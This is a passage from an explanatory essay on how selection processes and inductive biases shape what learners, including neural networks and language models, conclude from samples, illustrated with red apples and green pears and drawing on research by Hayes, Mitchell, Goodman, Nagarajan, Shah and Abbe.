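In the second experiment by Hayes and colleagues, a robot on an imaginary planet collected small round rocks containing "plaxium". Some of the 225 participants read that the robot's claw was too small for large rocks, and the others read that it picked rocks using a plaxium-sensitive camera. After two rocks, the groups gave similar ratings of how likely large rocks were to contain plaxium, presumably because two small rocks in a row could easily be chance. After six rocks, the ratings clearly differed, and after twelve, the camera group's ratings were much lower than the claw group's.

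Another 789 people were tested on whether they allow for how common each kind of case is. If large rocks are very rare, a camera that picks out plaxium may find only small ones even though the large ones contain it too, so finding no large ones is weaker evidence that they lack it. Participants saw a picture with six rocks of one size and one of the other. They used this information, but there was no clear sign that it shrank the gap between the cover stories, as the theory predicted it would. A fourth experiment, with 423 people, raised the ratio to about 25 to 1 and displayed it much more prominently. This time, when large rocks were rare, the groups did not clearly differ about the largest ones.

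The effect of the cover story is much better established than these refinements. It appeared in all nine experiments, including five listed in the paper's appendix. Only one of five attempts, the one with the prominent display, showed the effect depending strongly on how common the large rocks were. Sample size made no difference in a version that showed different groups 3, 8 or 20 birds. The 2017 paper had also reported that the effect shrank when the blood type of some birds was unknown, but the 2019 paper describes the evidence for this as unclear.

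In a pilot study, the researchers told participants that the animals were a random selection. The participants' estimates resembled those of the category group, but many said afterwards that they had stopped believing the selection was random after seeing only small birds. A learner that suspects a sorting machine reasons the same way when it takes a long run of red apples as evidence that a machine is sorting them.

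### Exceptions that the search had removed

These experiments mainly measured how far people extend a property to other kinds of thing. In the apple example, this corresponds to asking whether tomatoes are red too. The experiments were not designed to test whether people expect exceptions within the category, such as green apples. The answers about sparrows in the first experiment are the closest evidence on that question.

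Hayes and colleagues compared the participants' ratings with the predictions of a mathematical model of a reasoner that knows the selection process. The two matched closely overall, with correlations above 0.9 in three of the four experiments and 0.84 in the other, but they differed for the birds most like those in the boxes. When the sample had been screened for plaxium, the model predicted lower ratings than people gave for the chance that other small birds had it, because the screening would have removed any small bird without it. People seemed less likely to consider that such birds might have been removed.

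This result is worrying for anyone who relies on a sorted sample. Someone who has seen only apples picked for being red may correctly draw no conclusion about the colour of tomatoes, but still assume that the next apple will be red. However, in the fourth experiment, people who read about the camera and knew that small rocks were common gave lower ratings even to rocks of the same size as the sample. Some of them may have realised that the camera would have passed over small rocks without plaxium.

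The paper represents the selection process in the calculation by a function S(d), which is 1 for a case that can enter the sample and 0 for a case that cannot. Every case the learner has seen has S(d) = 1, so multiplying by S(d) changes nothing, but the selection process does change the set of cases with which the learner compares its observation. The learner has to calculate how probable a red apple was *among the cases that could have entered the sample*. The sorting machine lets only red apples through, so this probability is 1 for any stock.

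Infants also seem to consider how a sample was collected. In 2010 Hyowon Gweon, Joshua Tenenbaum and Laura Schulz showed 15-month-olds a box of blue and yellow balls, from which an experimenter took three blue balls and made each one squeak. The infants then received a yellow ball, and they squeezed it more often if the box had held mostly blue balls than if it had held mostly yellow ones. Taking three blue balls from a mostly yellow box looks deliberate, which suggests that yellow balls don't squeak.

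### Learning about the selection afterwards

The learner may find out about the sorting machine only after it has formed its rule. In *Changing your mind about the data*, Hayes, Pham and colleagues (2024) examined whether people can then reinterpret what they saw. An earlier study by Ransom and colleagues gave reason to doubt that they can, because explanations given after the evidence made little difference to its participants. That study used unfamiliar materials, such as rocks from an invented planet.

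With familiar animals, the explanation of how the sample was collected worked whether it came before or after the evidence. In two further experiments, participants read one explanation, saw the sample, and were then told that the explanation was wrong and given the correct one. They based their answers on the correct one. So people can reconsider a sample, at least when someone tells them plainly how it was collected. Outside the laboratory, often nobody tells them, and they may not suspect that anything is missing.

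Sometimes a person chooses the sample for a purpose. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* (Hayes, Navarro and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a substance found in dogs and wolves. If someone chose two animals at random and both turned out to produce it, the result fits "all canines" and "all mammals" equally well. If someone chose them from a list of animals that produce the substance, the pair strongly favours "all canines" over "all mammals". There are about 36 species of canine and 5,000 of mammal, so a random pick from a list of canines is almost 20,000 times as likely to yield a wolf and a dog as a random pick from a list of all mammals.

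In one experiment, 184 people rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how likely it was that a property of three animals extended to a whole class, such as all mammals. Some read that the examples had been "deliberately chosen to best illustrate the variety" of things with the property. Others read that the examples came from a student opening a book at random pages. The average rating was 4.3 for deliberately chosen examples and 5.2 for random ones, and the difference was largest when the three animals were similar. If someone trying to show variety picks a rabbit, a raccoon and a squirrel, the things with the property probably don't vary much.

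If a fruit grower set out to show the learner every colour of apple and brought only red ones, that would be much better evidence against green apples than twenty red apples picked at random, provided the grower was honest and knew the full range of colours.

### Language models and suspicious coincidences

A language model also has to generalise from the few examples a user puts in a prompt. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, 2025) tested whether models take account of how the examples were produced. They used the number game, in which a program produces a few numbers between 1 and 100 according to a hidden rule, and the player judges whether it would also produce some other number.

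Suppose a program with a hidden rule about the numbers from 1 to 100 produces 2, 16 and 4. These fit both "even numbers" and "powers of two". If the program picks at random from the numbers that satisfy its rule, three powers of two in a row would be unlikely under the broader rule. The range contains 50 even numbers and only 7 powers of two, so the three numbers are (50/7)³, or about 364, times as probable under the narrower rule. After a single number, the factor is only about 7. People tend to follow this logic and favour the narrower rule more strongly as they see more examples.

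The researchers gave 146 sets of numbers to five models, including Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o, and compared the answers with data from 606 people. They also wrote 181 similar sets of cities, where the rule might be "cities in Europe" or "capital cities". When asked directly, the models mostly showed no such shift towards the narrower rule. Many accepted almost anything, and Llama-3-8B accepted 85% of the numbers it was asked about, compared with 24% for people. GPT-4o showed a slight shift with three or four examples.

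GPT-4o answered questions about the properties of individual numbers almost perfectly, so lack of knowledge does not explain this in its case. When the prompt first listed those properties, such as "64 is even, a perfect square", GPT-4o behaved much like the human players. Showing it two worked examples that named a property before answering had a similar effect. The other models improved less consistently, and Gemma-2-9B showed no clear pattern.

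The prompts always described the numbers as the output of a program, so the test measured only whether models assume that the examples come from the rule. Unlike the bird experiments, it didn't compare different selection processes. A model that learned to favour narrow rules in every case could pass the test and still draw the same conclusion from sorted apples as from random ones. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones may do better.

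The results suggest stating the candidate rules in the prompt when using a language model to generalise from examples. Saying how the examples were chosen would also be sensible, though this study doesn't show how much that would help.

### Why a larger sample does not help

It is tempting to think that a large enough sample will make up for a bad selection process. An identity that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018 shows why it need not. Give every apple in the town's shops the value 1 if it is green and 0 if it is red, so that the average value is the share of green apples. Then, for any sample whatever,

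share of green in the sample − share of green in the shops = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

In this formula, f is the fraction of all the apples that are in the sample. The standard deviation σ measures how much the apples differ in colour. It would be zero if they were all the same colour, and with a tenth of them green it is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. The correlation between being green and being in the sample, across all 1,000 apples, is ρ. It is negative when selection favours red apples.

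The identity is exact and follows from the definition of a correlation. If a sorting machine works through the shops' whole stock and passes thirty red apples, the fraction f is 0.03, the square root is 5.7, and ρ is only about −0.06, yet the sample understates the share of green apples by the full ten percentage points. If the machine passes 300 red apples, ρ is about −0.22 and the error is still ten points. If it passes all 900, ρ is −1 because the sample contains every red apple and no green ones, and the error is still ten points even though the learner has nine-tenths of all the apples in town.

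Random sampling helps because it keeps the correlation ρ very small. Its size is typically about one divided by the square root of the population, or 0.03 for 1,000 apples and 0.00006 for 250 million people. In a large population, a selection process can therefore produce a correlation many times larger than random sampling would, but still too small to notice directly.

In 2021, several surveys tracked how many adults in the United States had received a first dose of a Covid-19 vaccine. The Delphi–Facebook survey collected about 250,000 responses a week, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey about 75,000 every two weeks. In a *Nature* paper that year, Valerie Bradley and colleagues compared both with official vaccination figures. In May, the Delphi–Facebook estimate was 17 percentage points too high and the Household Pulse estimate was 14 points too high. A panel run by Axios and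 Ipsos collected only about 1,000 responses a week but recruited people more carefully, and its estimates were reliable.

In the identity, 250,000 responses from about 250 million adults make f about 0.001 and the square root about 32. Since σ cannot exceed 0.5 for a yes-or-no question, a correlation of only roughly 0.01 between being vaccinated and answering the survey is enough to produce an error of 17 points. A simple random sample with a typical error that large would contain about nine people. Bradley and colleagues likewise concluded that a survey of 250,000 could be no more accurate than a random sample of ten.

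The usual formula would give those 250,000 responses a margin of error of about 0.2 points. More responses would have narrowed that margin without moving the estimate closer to the truth. Reweighting the answers, for example by age, removes only the part of the correlation that the chosen variables account for, and both surveys had already weighted their answers.

### Asthma patients and the colours of things in text

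A selection process can also mislead a learner about cases that are common in the sample. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes an example from a 1990s project. Researchers had trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. One model produced the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

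In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma really did die at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. The sample included many people with asthma but hardly any who had gone without intensive care, and those were the cases needed to decide whom to send home. A hospital that followed the rule learned from these records would have started sending asthma patients home without that care.

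More records from the same hospitals would have made the rule look better supported, because doctors would have kept sending asthma patients to intensive care. The project's most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients. They could see and remove the asthma rule in the simpler model, but they could not tell what similar patterns the network had learned.

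Writers select what a text sample contains by choosing what to mention. They tend to leave out the obvious, which researchers call *reporting bias*. Suppose writers in the town mention the colour of one red apple in a hundred, since everyone expects apples to be red, but of one green apple in five. The 900 red apples then produce 9 mentions and the 100 green ones produce 20. A learner that has only read about the apples would conclude that 69% of them are green, the opposite of the mistake the sorting machine causes.

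Cory Paik and colleagues measured this effect in 2021, in *The World of an Octopus*. They collected people's judgements of the usual colours of 521 common objects and compared them with the colours mentioned in text and with language models' predictions. The predictions matched the distorted proportions in text more closely than people's judgements. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people's judgements. An image of an apple usually shows its colour even if nobody would have thought to mention it, though photographers also choose what to photograph.

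### What could not have entered, and why

When checking a dataset, it helps to ask whether the collection process would have recorded the missing case if it existed. Hayes and colleagues describe a comparison by Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, who studied arguments from a lack of evidence. If a search engine's index covers almost the whole web, failing to find a page there is a fairly good reason to think the page doesn't exist, whereas its absence from a person's own bookmarks is no reason to think so.

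The next step is to find out why the case is absent, because the remedy depends on the reason. If green apples are rare, more deliveries from the same supplier will eventually include one. If a machine removes them, the learner needs a different supplier. If a shop assistant enters every green fruit as a pear, the green apples are already in the records under the wrong name, so someone has to check the labels.

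The people who collected the data can often answer more specific questions. How many cases did they reject, and why? Who declined to take part? Did anyone record a feature only when it seemed unusual? Did an earlier decision determine which outcomes they could observe? The last question is especially important for a personnel manager who studies current employees to learn what makes a good recruit, because the files don't show how the rejected applicants would have done.

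## Working out which of the fitting rules a learner will adopt

We can sometimes tell from how a sample was collected that it lacks green apples, but not how a learner will respond to one. Several rules usually fit the same sample, and the learner's answer depends on which it has adopted. In a small enough example, we can list all the rules that fit.

### The four rules that fit

Suppose the learner records two features of each fruit, its colour (red or green) and its shape (round or long), and has seen only red round apples and green long pears. Four of the 16 possible rules fit this sample, as counted earlier. They differ in whether they classify red long fruit and green round fruit as apples.

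| "It is an apple if it is ..." | Answer for a green round thing | Answer for a red long thing |
|---|---|---|
| red | Not an apple | Apple |
| round | Apple | Not an apple |
| red and round | Not an apple | Not an apple |
| red or round | Apple | Apple |

There are four possible pairs of answers for those combinations, and each pair appears once in the table. A single correctly labeled green apple eliminates "red" and "red and round". A red pear would then eliminate "red or round", leaving only "round".

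In *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of his 1997 textbook, Tom Mitchell uses the term *version space* for the set of rules that still fit the examples. The most direct way to learn is to list every permitted rule and delete those that conflict with an example. Here, the list shrinks from 16 rules to 8, 4, 2 and finally 1 as the learner sees one example of each kind of fruit.

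A learner that can choose its next example should ask about a case on which the remaining rules split evenly. Each answer then halves the list, as in twenty questions, so a learner with 1,000 rules left needs about ten questions. In Mitchell's example of Aldo and his sport, six rules fit the four recorded days. A good question is whether Aldo would enjoy his sport on a calm, sunny, warm day, because he would under three of the six rules.

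Deleting rules works only if the labels are right. If a shop assistant has labeled a green apple as a pear, the learner deletes the correct rule, "round", and no later example will restore it.

### Why a learner needs a bias

A learner can answer before it has narrowed the rules down to one. If all the remaining rules give the same answer for a new case, the learner can give that answer as confidently as if it had found the right rule. But when the learner permits every possible rule, the remaining ones never all agree about a kind of case it hasn't seen. For each rule that accepts green apples, another rejects them and is otherwise identical. Both fit a sample of only red apples, so the remaining rules always split evenly over green ones.

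Aldo's days have six features, which give 96 kinds of day and 2^96 possible rules, or about 8 × 10^28. Mitchell's learner considers only 973 of these rules, which are the lists of required conditions and the rule that Aldo never enjoys his sport. It can classify days it hasn't seen only because it excludes the other rules.

The same restriction changes the vote on green apples. It excludes "red or round", which is not a list of required conditions, so three rules remain instead of four. Two of those three reject a green apple. The learner has seen no more fruit, so the majority against green apples comes entirely from the restriction.

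Mitchell defines inductive bias as the smallest set of assumptions that would turn the learner's inference into a deduction. If someone added those assumptions to the training sample and the description of the new case, the answer would follow logically. Learners with different assumptions treat a green apple differently:

- A learner that only looks up past examples needs no assumptions, and gives no answer.
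- A learner that answers only when all the fitting lists of conditions agree assumes that the correct rule is such a list. It gives no answer either, because "round" and "red and round" disagree.
- A learner that adopts the narrowest fitting list also assumes that nothing is an apple unless its evidence implies that it is. It adopts "red and round", and rejects the green apple.

Stronger assumptions let the learner draw more conclusions, but those conclusions are only as good as the assumptions. Occasionally the sample reveals that an assumption is bad. Suppose the learner assumes that the rule is a list of conditions, then sees a red apple, a green apple and a round brown kiwi. A list that requires one colour excludes at least one apple, and a list that leaves colour out includes the kiwi, which is also round. No list fits the sample, so either the correct rule is not a list of conditions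 or one of the labels is wrong.

### Goodman's riddle

The features that a learner records also limit its rules, before it has seen any fruit. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why the choice of features matters in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing "grue" if it is green and was examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and was not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date was green, and therefore also grue. This evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules disagree about the color of emeralds not examined before that date.

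We can call an apple "reen" if it is red and someone inspects it before the end of this year, or if it is green and nobody inspects it by then. Twenty red apples inspected this year are also reen. But if all apples are reen, every apple that people first inspect next year will be green.

The definition of "reen" includes a date, which makes the word seem artificial, but Goodman argued that this depends on which words one starts with. People who grew up with "reen" and its opposite, "gred", which swaps the two colours, would need a date to define "red" as "reen if inspected before the end of the year, and otherwise gred".

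Goodman's own solution was to look at how people have used the words. They have made many successful predictions with "green" and none with "grue", so "green" is the better word for the next prediction. Like De Morgan's defence of general laws, this relies on experience with other things. For a computer program, the designer usually settles the riddle by choosing what the program records. A program that records only colour and shape cannot express "reen", but one that also records the date of each inspection can.

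Rules like "reen" are sometimes nearly right. For example, a sorting machine might pass only red apples to the learner and hold back many green ones. But only someone who knows about the machine has reason to expect this.

### No free lunch

In 1996 the computer scientist David Wolpert published a result now called a *no-free-lunch theorem*. If every possible rule is equally likely to be the true one, all learners have the same average accuracy on cases outside the training sample.

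The table of four rules shows why. A learner that has adopted "round" gets both unseen combinations right if "round" is true, both wrong if "red" is true, and one right if either of the other rules is true. Its average over the four rules is one out of two. A learner that adopts any other rule in the table, or tosses a coin, has the same average.

The theorem doesn't contradict the guarantee for random samples, because the guarantee also covers the kinds of case the learner has already seen. Without a restriction on the rules, the guarantee requires so many examples that the learner will have seen almost every kind of case.

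The usual reply is that, in real problems, some rules are true more often than others. Suppose "round" is the true rule in seven out of ten problems like this one, and each of the other rules is true in one out of ten. A learner that adopts "round" now averages 1.6 correct answers out of 2, and a learner that adopts "red" averages 0.4. Much the same reply applies to Goodman, because experience gives people good reason to think that fruit whose colour depends on when it was first inspected is rarer than fruit whose colour doesn't.

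This reply shows convincingly that some biases are better than others in the world as it is, and that a learner can do better than chance. But a general preference for simple rules, the most popular candidate for a good bias, doesn't settle whether a green apple counts as an apple. The rules "red" and "round" are equally short, so a learner needs some other reason to choose between them.

### How training chooses between colour and shape

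Most learning programs start with a set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and change them in small steps that reduce the error on the training sample, without ever listing their rules. This procedure, called *gradient descent*, has a bias that we can calculate in simple cases.

Suppose the program records red as 3 and green as −3, and round as 1 and long as −1. The larger numbers make colour the stronger signal, as it might be in a blurry photograph. A round, red apple is (3, 1) and a long, green pear is (−3, −1). The program multiplies colour by a weight a and shape by a weight b, adds the results, and answers "apple" if the total is positive. To leave a margin for error, apples must score at least 1 and pears at most −1. Both requirements reduce to the same condition, 3a + b ≥ 1.

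Many pairs of weights (colour, shape) satisfy this condition, including (0, 1), which uses shape alone, and (1/3, 0), which uses colour alone. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is (0.3, 0.1), with a sum of 0.1, compared with about 0.11 for colour alone and 1 for shape alone.

Gradient descent arrives at this mixture of colour and shape even though it isn't designed to. If both weights start at zero, each step for the red apple raises them in the ratio 3 to 1. Each step for the pear does the same, because its label and both its features have the opposite sign, so the weights keep that ratio throughout training. More generally, if some linear rule separates the examples, gradient descent with the usual measures of error approaches the direction of the smallest-weight rule. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020)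 builds on this result.

A green apple is the point (−3, 1). It scores 0.3 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8, so the program rejects it. A red pear scores 0.8, and the program accepts it as an apple.

These answers depend on the scale of the measurements, even when the fruit and the labels stay the same. If the designer had recorded colour as ±1 and shape as ±3, the weights would be (0.1, 0.3), and a green apple would score 0.8. Recording both features as ±1 would make the weights equal, and a green apple would score 0.

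### Simple features win

In a neural network, which passes its input through several layers of weights, the complexity of the boundary needed to use a feature matters as well as the feature's scale. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that uses it as well as possible. One threshold is enough if all the high values are apples and all the low ones are pears, but the boundary needs more pieces if apples and pears alternate in bands across the range of values.

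The researchers then built image collections in which either a simple feature or a complicated one was enough to identify the class. Each image had a handwritten digit, the simple feature, above a small photograph, the complicated one. In one class the digit was always 0 and the photograph showed a car, and in the other the digit was 1 and the photograph showed a truck. Four standard kinds of image network learned to classify the images perfectly. Swapping the photographs at random did not change the networks' answers, but swapping the digits at random reduced their accuracy to chance.

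The networks could use the photographs, since one reached 95.4% accuracy at telling the cars from the trucks without the digits. On artificial data, a network relied on a single simple feature even when 249 complicated ones were equally informative.

In another test, the simple feature could predict at most 95% of the labels, while each complicated feature could predict all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature and got about 95% of new cases right. The same kinds of network reached 100% when trained without that feature. So this preference for simple features can lower accuracy even on cases from the same source as the sample. Averaging several networks didn't remove the preference, and neither did *adversarial training*, which adds slightly altered examples designed to fool the network.

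The researchers built these datasets to make the effect visible, and only conjectured that it holds more widely. This was hard to establish partly because nobody had a general definition of a "feature". *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) rigorously defines the bias for networks with one hidden layer and shows that they have it. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) extends the concern to balanced data with no obvious shortcut, where the bias can harm one group of cases simply because the network treats that group as more complex than another.

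This suggests that the fruit learner will usually rely on colour rather than shape, because a few pixels are enough to show that something is red, whereas an outline involves many. Shah and colleagues give a similar example, in which a classifier that separates white swans from bears by colour does well on most bears but fails on polar bears.

### Why a few green apples may not be enough

In the linear example, adding one green apple to the training sample would make the program rely on shape alone. The weights would then have to satisfy −3a + b ≥ 1 as well as 3a + b ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that do are (0, 1). Nagarajan and colleagues noticed the same thing and treated it as a puzzle, because image classifiers often rely on backgrounds and colours even when the training sample contains counterexamples and the object's shape is enough to determine every label. They found two explanations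 for this reliance.

The first, which they call *geometric skew*, arises because some fruit is harder to classify by shape. Suppose colour is now recorded as ±1, and a typical apple has a shape value of 1 but a few misshapen red ones have only 0.2. The sample also contains one green apple, of typical shape, and a set of pears that mirrors the apples. To classify everything by shape alone, the program needs a weight of 5 for the misshapen apples to score 5 × 0.2 = 1. The sum of squares is then 25.

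A rule with a weight of 2/3 on colour and 5/3 on shape has a much smaller sum of squared weights, about 3.2, so the program adopts it. The misshapen red apples score 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 and the green apple scores −2/3 + 5/3 = 1. The rule gets every training example right, including the green apple. But a misshapen green apple scores −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so the program classifies it as a pear, although shape alone would have given the right answer.

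This happens because there are enough red apples to include awkward shapes, but too few green ones. Nagarajan and colleagues found a corresponding pattern in standard image collections, where the weights needed to separate the classes grow with the number of training images. They also proved bounds on the shortcut's weight. Let r be the weight needed to classify only the counterexamples by shape, divided by the weight needed to classify all the examples by shape. If the shortcut takes the values ±1, its weight lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. These bounds can be loose. In the fruit example r is 1/5, which gives a range from 0.11 to 4. The bounds are more informative when r is near 0 or 1. With very few counterexamples, r is close to 0 and the shortcut's weight is about 1 or more, which is enough to overturn a typical answer. When r is close to 1, the weight must be close to 0.

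The other explanation, *statistical skew*, concerns how long training lasts. Suppose 90% of the examples are red apples and green pears, 10% are green apples and red pears, and no fruit is misshapen. The smallest-weight rule uses only shape. But at the start of training every example pushes on the weights equally hard, so the net push on colour is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, compared with 1 for shape. The program therefore gains a large weight on colour in its first steps, which further training then has to remove.

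The ratio of the colour weight to the shape weight falls extremely slowly, because the updates to the weights shrink as the errors do. It falls roughly as 1 divided by the logarithm of the training time, so halving it requires squaring the number of training steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

To separate this effect from the geometric one, the researchers made two copies of a set of images. They added a marker that agreed with the label to one copy and a marker that disagreed with it to the other. Then they repeated the agreeing images until these outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Repetition adds no new images, so it cannot create a geometric skew. Networks trained on the repeated set still relied more on the marker than networks trained on the balanced set.

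The proofs cover linear rules in deliberately easy tasks, and according to the paper, more complicated models can fail in other ways. Still, the proofs are a good reason not to assume that a learner has dropped a shortcut just because its sample contained some exceptions.

### A feature that never changes

When the learner has to tell apples from red tomatoes, colour doesn't help because both are red. If an apple is (3, 1) and a tomato is (3, −1), where the second number now represents shape, the smallest-weight rule is (0, 1). This rule ignores colour, so it accepts a green apple with a score of 1.

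But a constant feature can still end up with a weight. Suppose the designer records the shapes as 2 and 0 instead of 1 and −1. The program then needs to subtract 1 from every score, which it normally does with a separate constant term. Colour can also do this, because it contributes the same amount for every red fruit. If the constant term counts towards the sum of squares like any other weight, the solution with the smallest sum puts −0.3 on colour and −0.1 on the constant term. These weights give red fruit the right score, but a green tomato scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the program classifies it as an apple.

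*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies what networks do with a feature that stays fixed throughout training. The networks' inputs are variables x1, x2 and so on, each equal to 1 or −1. Any function of such variables is a sum of products of different variables, with each product multiplied by a number. The *degree* of the function is the number of variables in its longest product. For example, x2 has degree 1 and x1x3x4 has degree 3.

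Suppose the true function is x1x2 + x1x3x4, and x1 equals 1 in every training example. Then x1x2 equals x2 and x1x3x4 equals x3x4 throughout the sample, so x2 + x3x4 fits it perfectly, as do infinitely many other functions. The degree of x2 + x3x4 is 2, compared with 3 for the true function.

Degree alone doesn't single out x2 + x3x4, because x1x2 + x3x4 also fits and has degree 2. Abbe and colleagues compare what they call *degree profiles*. They square the number in front of each product, add up the squares for products of the same length, and compare the totals for the longest products first. The total for products of two variables is 2 for x1x2 + x3x4 and 1 for x2 + x3x4. Exactly one fitting function has the lowest profile, and here it is x2 + x3x4.

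Several kinds of network learn this lowest-degree function, or something very close to it. When x1 later changes to −1, the true function becomes −x2 − x3x4, which is the learned function with its sign reversed, so the network is wrong whenever the answer is not zero.

For apples and tomatoes, the same preference leads to the correct answer. Let c be colour (1 for red) and s be shape (1 for apple-shaped). The rule "apple-shaped" is s, which has degree 1. "Apple-shaped and red" is (c + s + cs − 1)/2, which has degree 2, as do the two other rules that fit the sample. A learner with this preference therefore adopts "apple-shaped" and accepts the green apple. If "apple" applied only to red fruit, the same learner would wrongly call every green apple-shaped fruit an apple.

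In the task with apples and pears, the bias doesn't favour colour or shape. The two are always equal in that sample, and the fitting function with the lowest profile is (c + s)/2. This function gives a green apple a score of 0, the same tie as in the linear example with equal scales.

Abbe and colleagues proved their result for three simplified kinds of network. One is a *random features* model, in which training changes only the last layer of weights. Its random inner layers represent long products only weakly, so using them would require large weights, which the smallest-weight solution avoids. The other two are kinds of linear network, for which the proofs cover a single fixed input and small initial weights. These networks learn the constant term in the last layer first, and that term makes the contribution that the fixed input could have made.

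For Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, they have experiments but no proof. In tests with 15 inputs, Transformers that could read all the inputs in both directions came very close to the lowest-degree function. The preference is weaker in several situations:

- With few irrelevant inputs it can fade or vanish. A Transformer that learned a product of four variables, one of them fixed, almost recovered the true function when there were no other inputs.
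- Ordinary multi-layer networks learned a mixture of the lowest-degree function and the true one, and large training steps can increase the share of the true one.
- In *causal* Transformers, each position can draw only on earlier positions, as in most language models. When the researchers also removed the information about position, the result depended on where the relevant inputs were. With the first input fixed and x1x2 as the true function, the network learned about 0.45x2 + 0.55x1x2. For most other placements it learned almost exactly the lowest-degree function.

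A network will often ignore a feature that never varied in training, but not always. Nagarajan and colleagues drew a line on every image in a standard photograph collection and made the line brighter in the test images. Although the line carried no information about the labels, brightening it lowered an image network's accuracy by at least 27%.

### Rules or resemblance

A learner may also classify a new case by its overall resemblance to past examples. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, designed a test to distinguish this from rule-following. Their basic example used coloured shapes with made-up names. In an equivalent example with fruit, the learner trains on one of three samples and then classifies a green apple.

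| Training sample | Following the simplest rule | Going by resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Red apples, green pears | Depends on which feature is easier to learn | Depends on which feature is easier to learn |
| Red apples, red pears | Apple | Apple |
| Red apples, red pears, green pears | Apple | Undecided |

The last sample is the informative one because the two kinds of learner respond to it differently. A learner that looks for the simplest rule reasons that red things can be apples or pears, so colour doesn't matter. A learner that goes by resemblance finds that a green apple has the shape of a red apple but the colour of a green pear. The green pears make the task harder for that learner, even though their labels are correct and consistent with the rule "round".

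The researchers ran this test on a small network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The irrelevant feature was whether a review contained the word "film", and they held back one combination of word and verdict from training. When no training review contained the word, the network classified 84% of the held-back reviews correctly. Accuracy fell to 30% when the word appeared in training only with the opposite verdict, and to 20% when the presence or absence of the word perfectly predicted the verdict.

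Photographs of faces gave similar results. In one comparison, a network trained to recognise men correctly identified about 60% of blond men. After the researchers removed the blond women from its training sample, it correctly identified about 75% of blond men, even though the removed examples had been correctly labelled.

In a simpler task with points on a plane, linear models followed rules, while Gaussian processes relied on similarity to stored examples. Neural networks fell in between, and the smallest one was closer to the linear models. The paper doesn't treat either approach as a defect. A rule learner handles new combinations better, but it may extend its rule to rare cases that are exceptions.

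### Three objects in every picture

All these learners had to choose a label, whereas a program that produces new examples has a task closer to predicting the colour of apples. Such a program does not always repeat what was constant in its sample. In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) trained two kinds of image generator that were common at the time, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, on pictures that all contained exactly three objects. The generated pictures typically contained between two and five.

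Each experiment used at least 100,000 pictures, so the sample was large enough for the generators to learn the regularity. Generators trained on pictures with six dots produced pictures with four to nine dots. Other features that were constant in training varied less in the new pictures. The generators closely copied the size or position of a disc when it was the same in every training picture. When every training disc was, for example, 30% red, the proportion of red in the new discs varied more, following a bell curve around 30%.

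When half the training discs were 30% red and half were 40% red, the generators most often produced discs that were 35% red, though no training disc was. When the two values were 30% and 90%, the generators produced two separate groups of discs, with very few in between.

Image generators therefore don't always treat a constant feature of their training data as a rule. But the exceptions they produced were close to what they had seen. A generator trained on red apples might produce some that are slightly orange, and nothing in these results suggests that it would produce green ones. The experiments also date from 2018, and today's image generators work differently enough that someone would have to repeat the experiments to see whether the results still hold.

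### Is the colour rule a mistake?

Suppose every chair a learner has seen was red, and nothing else it saw was red. It concludes that chairs are red things, so it would not call a blue chair a chair. This rule made no errors on the sample, and it will make none later if the same is true wherever the learner works. Most people would still say that the learner has misunderstood what a chair is.

Nagarajan and colleagues' definition of a spurious feature partly supports the learner. They start from a collection of populations in which someone might apply the rule, and look for the rule whose worst result across them is best. A feature is *spurious* if that rule ignores it. If every chair in the collection is red, colour is a good sign of a chair. Adding a shop with blue chairs makes colour spurious, even though the learner's sample is the same in both cases.

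People who object to the colour rule are using knowledge that the learner lacks. They know what chairs are for and have seen them in other colours. They also have a bias of their own, long known to psychologists, which is that people tend to extend an object's name to things of the same shape. That bias works well for chairs and apples but would work poorly for paint samples, which differ only in colour.

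This defence works only when the sample contains no evidence against the colour rule. The networks that relied on a feature with 95% accuracy, while a perfect one was available, were trained on examples that this feature misclassified. The program that still put weight on colour also had a green apple in its sample. Both did worse than their samples allowed, and it is fair to call that a fault in the learning method.

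A learner that has seen no green apples can still be too confident when it classifies one. Colour and shape gave the same answer for every fruit in its sample, but they give different answers for a green apple. The learner could treat this conflict as a warning and decline to answer, as Mitchell's more cautious learners do. The networks that Shah and colleagues studied could not do this because they had stopped using the complicated feature altogether, and they remained just as confident when it contradicted the simple one.

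Someone who wants the learner to classify by shape has to provide that preference from outside the sample. It helps to know first which rule the learner has adopted. The learner's score on the training sample won't show this, because "red", "round", "red and round" and "red or round" all score 100%.

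## Testing the rule on kinds of case that the sample lacks

People usually check a learned rule with a *held-out test*. Before training, they set aside a random part of the collection, and afterwards they score the rule on those unseen examples. Suppose the collection holds 1,000 red apples and 1,000 green pears, and a tester sets aside 200 of each. The learner trains on the rest and adopts the rule "apple if red", which gets all 400 held-out fruits right.

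The tester then takes the learner to an orchard where 20% of the apples are green. The learner recognises every red apple and none of the green ones, which is 80% of the apples there.

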